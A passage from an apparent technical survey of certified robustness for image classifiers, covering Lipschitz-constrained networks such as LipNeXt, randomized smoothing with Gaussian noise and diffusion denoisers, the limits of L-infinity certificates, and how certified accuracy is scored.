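| SOC | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal, apart from the error of cutting off the series |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal: reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of θ's columns |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | Never lengthens a vector, but may shorten it |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | Never increases distances; includes the activation and a residual connection |

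With two inputs, A has one free parameter, a. SOC rotates the input by a radians and Cayley rotates it by 2·arctan(a), so Cayley can approach but never reach a half-turn.

Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in an image, make this harder. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and Cayley and BRO layers apply their formula to each of these matrices. Every such layer therefore needs a transform and an inverse transform, even at prediction time. Each training step must also evaluate the formula and differentiate through it. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many of these layers in one software library.

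### LipNeXt: moving the constraint into the optimiser

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid these formulas by training orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would make a matrix X slightly non-orthogonal. Their optimiser instead does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary gradient G and removes the part that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, leaving G − X(XᵀG + GᵀX)/2.
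2. It converts the result into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, one for which Δᵀ = −Δ.
3. It replaces X with X·exp(Δ). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow. Large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + … are nearly exact. LipNeXt stops at the squared term when Δ is smallest, adds a third or fourth power for larger steps, and computes the full exponential only when the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) reaches 1.

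For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, stopping at the squared term stretches vectors by about one part in ten million, which would add up to about 1% over 100,000 such steps. LipNeXt therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data. To damp the training path, it also returns to an earlier matrix after a fixed number of steps and applies half of the accumulated update. Averaging the old and new matrices directly would break orthogonality.

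This optimiser handles square matrices but not convolution kernels, and Brau and colleagues know of no comparable method that works on kernels directly. LipNeXt therefore combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the channels by one position and leaving the others in place.

The choice follows from a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time. With circular padding, where pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. The reason is easiest to see on a row of pixels with a kernel (a, b, c). Two images that each contain one bright pixel, in different places, are perpendicular vectors. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles, so the two outputs,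 which are shifted copies of the kernel, must be perpendicular too. Copies two positions apart overlap in only one place, which gives ac = 0, so a or c is zero. Copies one position apart then show that only one entry can be non-zero.

Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, but it holds only when the kernel is small compared with the image. On a row of four pixels, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves every length. The exception doesn't affect the usual three-by-three kernels on images of ordinary size.

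Each LipNeXt block computes

Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X now stands for the block's input, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S is the shift and b is a bias. The learned term p marks each position, so that the network can tell where the edges are despite the circular padding. R and Rᵀ ensure that the shift affects different combinations of channels in different blocks. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At the end, the network takes the L2 norm of each channel over all positions. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs.

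Each block shifts one-sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions. Removing the shift lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. Leaving out either of the optimiser's stabilising steps lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

LipNeXt's main benefit is that it scales to larger networks. On ImageNet, the earlier networks in the comparison had at most 86 million parameters, while the two LipNeXt models had 1 billion and 2 billion. A pass through the training data took 8.9 minutes for the smaller LipNeXt model and 10.5 minutes for an 86-million-parameter network with BRO layers, on equivalent hardware. LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRO's Fourier transforms need complex-number arithmetic, which current software handles less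 efficiently. The larger models also raised certified accuracy.

### Why standard attention has no global bound

LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but leaves out attention, their central operation. For each token, such as a word or an image patch, attention computes a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

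A small example shows why this rules out a global Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, s, t and −t, and all the learned weights are 1. The first token's output is an average of the three, with weights proportional to exp(s²), exp(st) and exp(−st). At s = 0, the average is 0. A small change in s shifts weight between −t and t, and the output changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 when t = 1, 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases, so no single L holds for all inputs.

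Pixel values are limited, so attention does have a finite constant on real images, but the known bounds are large. Luo and colleagues list one with the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For an image cut into 196 patches, that factor alone is 38,612 in every attention layer. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, can also have a very large constant because it divides by a standard deviation that can be close to zero.

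Researchers have proposed replacements for dot-product attention. L2 attention computes the weights from the distances between tokens instead of their products. Its Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the magnitude of the input values, but the bound still grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as √n·log n. LipsFormer scales the tokens to a common length before comparing them, and also replaces layer normalisation. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer from its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

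### Training for large margins

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still produce useless certificates. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, encourages larger margins but has no target radius. If two images with different predictions are a distance D apart, their margins can't add up to more than √2·L·D, so a wider margin around one image may leave less for another. The loss function determines how training makes this trade-off.

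Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes, L = 1 and the target radius ε is 0.5. An image with a margin of 0.6 has a certified radius of 0.42, which is below the target. Adding 0.71 to the wrong class's score puts that class ahead by 0.11 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.44 to 0.75. Training therefore treats a correct but uncertified prediction as an error. If the target is far too large, the network does best by giving the same answer for every input.

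Later losses change how training distributes the effort:

- A temperature parameter controls how strongly the loss favours margins beyond the target. Higher values help at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.
- GloRo adds an "uncertified" class, whose score is the best rival's score plus √2·L·ε. The network certifies an input exactly when this class does not win.
- EMMA adapts the added amounts to each image, so that training concentrates on the rivals that are actually close.
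- Logit annealing, introduced with BRO layers, reduces the pressure on images whose margins already exceed the target comfortably.

### Counterparts for the L-infinity norm

Luo and colleagues prove a general formula that gives a radius of q(x)/(2L) for L-infinity perturbations, where L is now the Lipschitz constant when changes in both the input and the scores are measured by their largest entry. The factor is 2 because a perturbation of size ε can lower the predicted class's score by L·ε while raising a rival's by the same amount.

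Orthogonal layers don't help with L-infinity certificates because they can increase the L-infinity norm. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees can give (√2, 0), which raises the norm from 1 to 1.41. The L-infinity Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest row sum of absolute weights. This is 2 for both layers of the two-neuron network, so L is at most 4, and the certified L-infinity radius at (1, 0.3) is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Interval bounds have the same limit at that point because both methods add up the worst case for each neuron separately. With only two inputs, converting the L2 certificate of 0.3 gives a larger L-infinity radius of 0.3/√2 = 0.21.

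Limiting every row sum to 1 would force each neuron to compute little more than a weighted average. L-infinity-distance networks replace the linear layer instead. Each neuron stores a vector w and computes

‖z − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any entry of its input z and the matching entry of w, plus a bias. By the triangle inequality, changing every entry of z by at most ε changes this output by at most ε. The whole network therefore has a constant of 1 for any choice of w and b, and training needs no constraint. But only the entry furthest from w affects the output, so the gradient usually reaches just one input per neuron, which makes training difficult.

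SortNet lets a neuron use more of its input. Each neuron sorts the differences |zᵢ − wᵢ| and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives an L-infinity-distance neuron, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that SortNet can reproduce any network of these neurons exactly. Putting all the weight on the second-largest difference gives a neuron that responds only if at least two entries are far from w, a condition that a single L-infinity-distance neuron can't detect.

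### One run per certificate, and what it costs

Once the constant is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division, whereas randomized smoothing takes thousands of runs. The certificate is also deterministic.

To get these certificates, developers have to train a special network from scratch, without standard attention or layer normalisation, and accept lower accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt classified 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly when trained for an L2 radius of 36/255, and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

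The certificate also depends on computing L correctly. Many implementations estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term that makes the estimate an upper bound with high probability if the iteration runs from many random starting points. A newer method, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above, so its estimate is an upper bound even if it stops early.

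Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt's low-precision training. They also describe a formal verification project that found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

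## L2 certificates from randomized smoothing

Unlike Lipschitz certificates, randomized smoothing works with any base classifier f, because it uses only f's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The share of copies that f assigns to each class changes slowly as the input moves, even if f's prediction changes abruptly.

### From privacy to robustness

The first certificate of this kind came from differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let M(x) be the random output of a network with a noise layer. Privacy with parameters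 a and b means that

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ eᵃ·P(M(x + δ) ∈ S) + b

for every set S of outputs and every perturbation δ within the budget. Let m_c(x) be the average score of class c over the noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The inequality carries over to these averages, so m_c(x) ≤ eᵃ·m_c(x + δ) + b. This limits how far the winning class can fall. Swapping x and x + δ limits how far a rival can rise. Together, the two limits guarantee the prediction if the winner's average score exceeds

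e²ᵃ·(the best rival's average score) + (1 + eᵃ)·b.

Any computation on a differentially private output is also differentially private, so the layers after the noise can have any form. The noise can also go into a small separate network in front of the original one. Lecuyer and colleagues used this method to certify predictions of Google's Inception network on ImageNet, at a time when other certified defences handled only small networks.

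Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) improved on this loose bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. When the input moves by δ, the divergence between the original and shifted distributions of noisy inputs is proportional to ‖δ‖²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Running a network on those inputs can't increase the divergence. They calculated the smallest divergence at which another class could become the most probable, so a perturbation that produces a smaller divergence can't change the prediction.

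Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that the vote shares can justify. The three bounds give the following radii for σ = 0.5 if 90% of noisy copies vote for the winner and 10% for its only rival:

| Bound | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy, with the standard calibration of Gaussian noise | 0.20 |
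| Rényi divergence | 0.52 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.64 |

### The radius and its proof

The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. Suppose f gives class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives every other class to at most a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g(x + δ) = A for every δ with L2 norm below

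R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x. An attack moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ without changing its shape. The defender knows that f assigns A to at least a share p_A of the old cloud and needs a guarantee for the new one. The guarantee must therefore hold for the worst base classifier that fits this bound, which is the one that assigns A to as little of the new cloud as possible.

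This worst classifier should answer A at points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²)).

The ratio grows in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore outputs A on the points with the lowest ratios, up to a share p_A of the old cloud, and another class everywhere else, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same share of the old cloud must replace some of these points with higher-ratio ones, so it contains more of the new cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

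The rest is a calculation along a single line, because only the position in the direction of δ matters:

1. The worst classifier answers A where δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖·Φ⁻¹(p_A).
2. The attack moves the cloud towards this boundary by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so A keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
3. By the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
4. Φ is an increasing function, so A still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

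If p_A is at least 0.9, no rival can have a share above 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so for σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce A's share to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 to 50%. If the defender also knew that no rival had more than 5%, the radius would be 0.73. Most implementations set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives the shorter formula used earlier, R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

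The theorem can be restated as a Lipschitz bound, which connects it to Lipschitz networks. For any network f, the score Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + η) = c)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. So the smoothed scores have a known Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the network, and R is the gap between the top two scores divided by 2/σ.

### Why Gaussian noise fits the L2 norm

The density of this noise depends only on the L2 distance from its centre, so the overlap between the noise distributions around x and x + δ depends only on the L2 length of δ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius R is tight. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier, such as the flat-boundary one from the proof, has the same vote shares at x but a different winner at x + δ. A defender who knows only the vote shares can therefore certify exactly the perturbations in an L2 ball of radius R.

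If f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change its predictions and R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so g is usually robust somewhat beyond R.

Other noise distributions suit other norms. Li, Wang and colleagues use Laplace noise, whose density decreases with L1 distance, and obtain an L1 radius of −λ·ln(1 − p₁ + p₂), where λ is the scale of the noise and p₁ and p₂ are the two largest vote shares. This bound is also tight when there are two classes.

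### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the certifier estimates them from random samples. The standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues is:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α, usually with α = 0.001.
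4. If the bound is above one half, return the class with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh samples because a class may win the vote in step 1 partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its share. If step 1 picks the wrong class, the bound will almost certainly be below one half and the certifier will abstain.

The bound is lower than the observed share, and the difference shrinks as the number of samples grows. To establish a share of at least 0.9 at α = 0.001, the candidate needs 99 votes out of 100, about 930 out of 1,000, or about 90,300 out of 100,000.

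Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove a share of 100%. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. The limit rises very slowly with more samples:

| Unanimous samples | Largest certifiable radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
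| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

These limits apply even to a model that gives every input the same answer and is therefore perfectly robust. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet models of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cullen and colleagues point out that the copies can run in parallel, though small devices have little capacity for this. Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

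Much of the computation goes into measuring each radius as precisely as possible for a benchmark. A deployed system only has to check whether the radius exceeds its perturbation budget. For a budget of 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the vote share must exceed Φ(1) = 0.841, and 40 unanimous votes are enough to establish that at α = 0.001. Closer votes take more samples, and the number isn't known in advance. The certifier can't check an ordinary confidence bound after every sample and stop at the first success, because each check is another chance to be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) solves this with confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the certifier can stop as soon as the bound is high enough.

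### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α over the noise samples, the procedure either abstains or returns a class and a radius that are correct for g. If the samples gave a valid bound, the certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. However, the certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, while a deployed system estimates g's answer from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and this estimate has its own small chance of error.

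Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% failure rate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The first objection stands wherever a rule demands a deterministic proof, because the chance of failure can't reach zero. But lowering the rate takes relatively little extra sampling. Certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 can produce up to 50 invalid bounds on average. Setting α to 0.00000002 for each image reduces the chance of even one invalid bound to 0.1%. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the limit on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ, and 2.6 times as many samples would restore it.

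The theorem makes no assumption about how the attacker chose δ, so it holds against the usual white-box attacker, who knows everything except the random numbers the system will draw. If the system reused the same 100,000 noise vectors, an attacker could search for an input that the classifier mostly gets wrong when those particular vectors are added, and the confidence bound would no longer be valid. The system should therefore draw new noise after each input arrives. An attacker can also submit the same input repeatedly in the hope that one draw produces an error, so a system that receives many queries needs a smaller α.

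### Denoising before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f classifies very noisy images correctly. With σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph typically has an L2 norm of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so its votes are spread over many classes. Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. therefore trained their base classifiers on images with added Gaussian noise. Later methods target the smoothed classifier g. SmoothAdv, from 2019, trains on adversarial examples for g, and MACER, from 2020, adjusts the weights to enlarge the certified radii.

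The methods above require training a classifier specifically for smoothing. Salman and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with denoised smoothing, which places a denoiser D, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier f. The combination f(D(x + η)) is another base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. The denoiser can learn either to reproduce the clean image or to produce an image that the classifier labels the same as the clean one. Salman and colleagues found the second goal gave better results.

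In 2022 Carlini and colleagues removed the need to train a denoiser. Diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators, learn to remove Gaussian noise of every strength. During training, such a model sees images of the form

√ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·e,

where e is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe how to match this to smoothing. The certifier finds the step at which √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) equals σ and multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ. For σ = 0.5, on the same pixel scale, ᾱ is 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the noise, and subtracting the estimate gives a cleaned image for the classifier.

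Carlini and colleagues remove the noise in a single step, rather than the many small steps an image generator would use, because repeated steps take longer and their errors accumulate. The cleaned image equals x + σ·(e − ê), where ê is the model's estimate of the noise e, so the same error in ê distorts the image more at higher noise levels. The denoiser also adds a lot of computation because it has to run on every noisy copy. In recent ImageNet experiments it has 552 million parameters, more than the classifier that follows it.

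### Stronger variants from 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors. For each training image, they draw random noise, change it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result. On ImageNet, their certified accuracies are higher than those of ordinary diffusion smoothing at every radius tested, including 74% against 68% at a radius of 0.5. However, they tested only 100 images, so the difference at that radius is six images.

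Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replace the denoiser and the classifier with one network. They first train it to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different representations to different images. They then fine-tune it on class labels. A noisy copy needs only one pass through this network, which cuts computation by a factor of 85 on average. They also report certified accuracy on ImageNet averaging 5.3% higher than diffusion smoothing's.

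Other work adapts the noise or the denoising to each input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the received image to guide a many-step diffusion process, and returns to differential privacy to bound a perturbation's total influence over all the steps. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and to certify that σ stays constant for nearby inputs. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 still certified more images than this method at radii up to 1.5.

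Two proposals from 2026 replace most of the noisy runs with an approximation. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a separate set of inputs to calibrate how far its predictions can be trusted. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats the network as linear near the input, which gives an approximate formula for how noise affects its scores. It then draws random class probabilities from this formula, which takes far less compute than running the network, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices.

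The confidence bound that Lin and colleagues compute covers only the error from sampling their formula, although they argue that their certificates are valid. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's vote share. If the approximation overstates that share, the certified radius can be too large. A linear approximation is least reliable when the noise is strong. Until somebody bounds the approximation error for the network being certified, such a certificate is weaker than one from ordinary sampling.

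### The L-infinity barrier

An L2 radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of r/√d, so the L2 radius of 0.64 from the worked example guarantees only 2.9/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42/255 on ImageNet. Covering the usual CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, that takes a vote share of 99.975%. With a vote share of 90%, it takes σ = 1.36, which is larger than the full range of pixel values from black to white.

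Changing the noise distribution can't help much against L-infinity attacks, even though Laplace noise suits the L1 norm. Suppose the noise has standard deviation τ in each entry, and the attacker changes every entry by ε, up or down. A base classifier can add up a noisy copy's changes from x over all d entries, counting changes in the attacker's direction as positive and the others as negative. The attack shifts this sum by d·ε, while independent noise shifts it by only about √d·τ, because random changes in different entries partly cancel. Once ε is a few times larger than τ/√d, the classifier can therefore tell attacked copies from clean ones and vote differently on them.

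Correlated noise doesn't remove the problem. The variance of the sum, averaged over all 2ᵈ sign patterns, is still d·τ², so the attacker can choose a pattern for which it is no larger than that. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, then implies that no noise distribution can certify an L-infinity radius above 4τ/√d if the defender knows only that the vote share is at least 90%. Gaussian noise already achieves 1.28τ/√d, so other noise could improve the radius by at most a factor of about three. On ImageNet, certifying a radius of 8/255 would require τ to be at least 3.0, three times the full pixel range.

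Three groups proved general versions of this limit in 2020:

- Yang and colleagues showed that a method which uses only the vote shares cannot reach useful certified accuracy at L-infinity radii much above 1/√d when d is large.
- Blum and colleagues calculated how much noise a certificate needs. To certify an L-infinity radius of ε for every base classifier, the standard deviation must grow in proportion to ε·√d in almost every pixel, which hides the content of a large image.
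- Kumar and colleagues studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across entries. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the same rate as for Gaussian noise.

The barrier applies to certificates that treat f as a black box and count its predictions on noisy inputs. Bound propagation uses the network's weights, so these theorems don't apply to it.

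The dependence on d also assumes a fixed noise level. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger versions of an image remain recognisable under stronger noise. Enlarging a photograph from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over a block divides the noise by 4. The certifier can therefore use four times as much noise, which makes the L2 radius four times larger. Because √d is also four times larger, the L-infinity radius stays the same. Extra pixels reduce the L-infinity radius only if the classifier depends on the fine detail they add, because the noise then can't increase as much.

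## How certified defences are scored

Evaluators compare defences by certified accuracy at a fixed budget, which is the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at that budget.

### A test with ten images

Suppose an evaluator runs one attack and one certifier on ten images. The last column shows what an unlimited search would find, which the evaluator normally doesn't know.

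| Images | Clean prediction | Attack | Certifier | Can the prediction change within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | fails | proof | no |
| 5–6 | correct | fails | no proof | no |
| 7 | correct | fails | no proof | yes |
| 8 | correct | succeeds | no proof | yes |
| 9 | wrong | not needed | proof | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | no proof | yes |

The model's clean accuracy is 80%. Its empirical robust accuracy is 70%, because the attack changes only one of the eight correct answers. The true robust accuracy is 60% and the certified accuracy is 40%. Image 9 has a valid certificate but doesn't count towards any of these scores, because the certified prediction is wrong.

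The same order holds for every model, test set and budget:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The first inequality follows from soundness, and the second holds because every successful attack produces a real adversarial example.

In this example, the evaluator knows only that the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 70%. A better certifier could raise the lower bound to 60%, and a better attack could reduce the upper bound to 60%. A complete verifier with enough time would do both by proving images 5 and 6 robust and finding the adversarial example that the attack missed on image 7.

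### From test images to inputs under attack

People who deploy a model want to know how often it will be right on new inputs that somebody may have attacked. Mangal and colleagues connect this to certified accuracy in their Theorem 5.3. Let D be the distribution of clean inputs, F the model and F* the correct labelling. An attacker is any rule that chooses a perturbation of size at most ε for each clean input, possibly at random. The theorem makes two assumptions:

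- Clean inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart.
- The correct label stays the same everywhere within ε of a clean input.

Then, for every such attacker,

accuracy of F on attacked inputs ≥ certified accuracy of F on clean inputs.

The proof follows one clean input x that counts towards certified accuracy:

1. The model is right on x, so F(x) = F*(x).
2. The attacker replaces x with x + δ, and the certificate guarantees that F(x + δ) = F(x).
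3. The correct label hasn't changed either, so F*(x + δ) = F*(x).
4. Therefore F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), and the model is still right.

Every input that counts towards certified accuracy stays correct under attack. Other inputs may also stay correct, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

The proof uses only the second assumption, but that assumption can't hold unless images from different classes are more than 2ε apart. If a cat image and a dog image were only 1.5ε apart, their balls would overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels. If the assumption fails, a model can raise its certified accuracy by making mistakes. Suppose a change within the budget can turn a handwritten 3 into a genuine 8. A certificate that the model labels every image within the budget as a 3 then guarantees that it will misread the 8.

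The classes in standard datasets seem to be far enough apart for the usual L-infinity budgets. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes is about 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.737 for MNIST. The required separation is twice the budget, which is 0.063 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.6 for MNIST at 0.3. Because an L2 distance is never smaller than the matching L-infinity distance, the CIFAR-10 figure also covers L2 budgets up to 0.106. Larger L2 budgets need a separate measurement. All these distances come from a finite set of images, and a new image could lie closer to another class.

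The theorem concerns certified accuracy over the whole distribution, but an evaluator measures it on a sample. Mangal and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that if the evaluator draws n test inputs independently from that distribution, then with 95% confidence the true certified accuracy is at least the measured value minus √(ln 20/(2n)).

| Test images | Subtract from the measured score |
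|---|---|
| 10,000 (the full CIFAR-10 test set) | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 500 (1% of the ImageNet validation set) | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 12.2 points |

The bound applies to a model chosen before the test. If developers try many versions and report the one that scores best on the test images, the score is partly luck. The bound also does not cover inputs from a different source, such as a new camera.

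### Whether robustness must lower accuracy

Many papers describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Mangal and colleagues trace the theoretical case for it to a 2019 model by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes follow overlapping Gaussian distributions. Two nearly identical inputs can then have different correct labels, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Mangal and colleagues reply that the definition of an adversarial example presupposes that a small change doesn't alter the correct label. When the classes are at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

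For two classes, A and B, it is easy to construct one. Let d_A(x) be the distance from x to the nearest clean input of class A, define d_B(x) in the same way, and set

f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2.

The classifier answers A when f is positive and B when it is negative. Moving x by a distance t changes d_A and d_B by at most t each, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At a clean input of class A, d_A is 0 and d_B is at least 2ε, so f is at least ε. The classifier is therefore correct at every clean input, and the Lipschitz certificate there has a radius of at least ε. Mangal and colleagues cite a more general result by Leino (2023), in which the Lipschitz certificate equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

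Building this classifier requires knowing every clean input in advance, but a developer has only a training set. Labelling new photographs by their nearest training image works badly. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal function may be hard to learn. Approximating it with a ReLU network also takes more capacity than learning a boundary that is robust but hard to certify.

The theorem therefore shows that the task itself doesn't force a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, but current methods still have one. Hu and colleagues compare Lipschitz networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. A network with AOL layers certifies 49.0% of images at an L2 radius of 108/255, while their own 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 43.3%. But the AOL network correctly classifies only 71.6% of clean images, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

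More training data can improve both clean and certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training set, the same LipNeXt network's clean accuracy rose to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose to 54.9%. This would be expected if much of the trade-off between the two comes from limited training data.

### The scores so far

The table lists some of the strongest results with enough detail to compare. All the LipNeXt figures come from Hu and colleagues. For smoothing, the clean accuracy is only a lower bound. It follows from the certified accuracy, since every image counted as certified is also classified correctly without an attack.

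| Dataset and budget | Method | Date | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | Network trained for L2 (Jiang and colleagues) | 2024 | deterministic | 78.6% | at least 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Network trained for L-infinity (Jiang and colleagues) | 2024 | deterministic | 51.8% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | LipNeXt with synthetic images | 2026 | deterministic | 92.7% | 81.7% |
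| CIFAR-10, L2 72/255 | same network | 2026 | deterministic | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 108/255 | same network | 2026 | deterministic | 92.7% | 55.8% |
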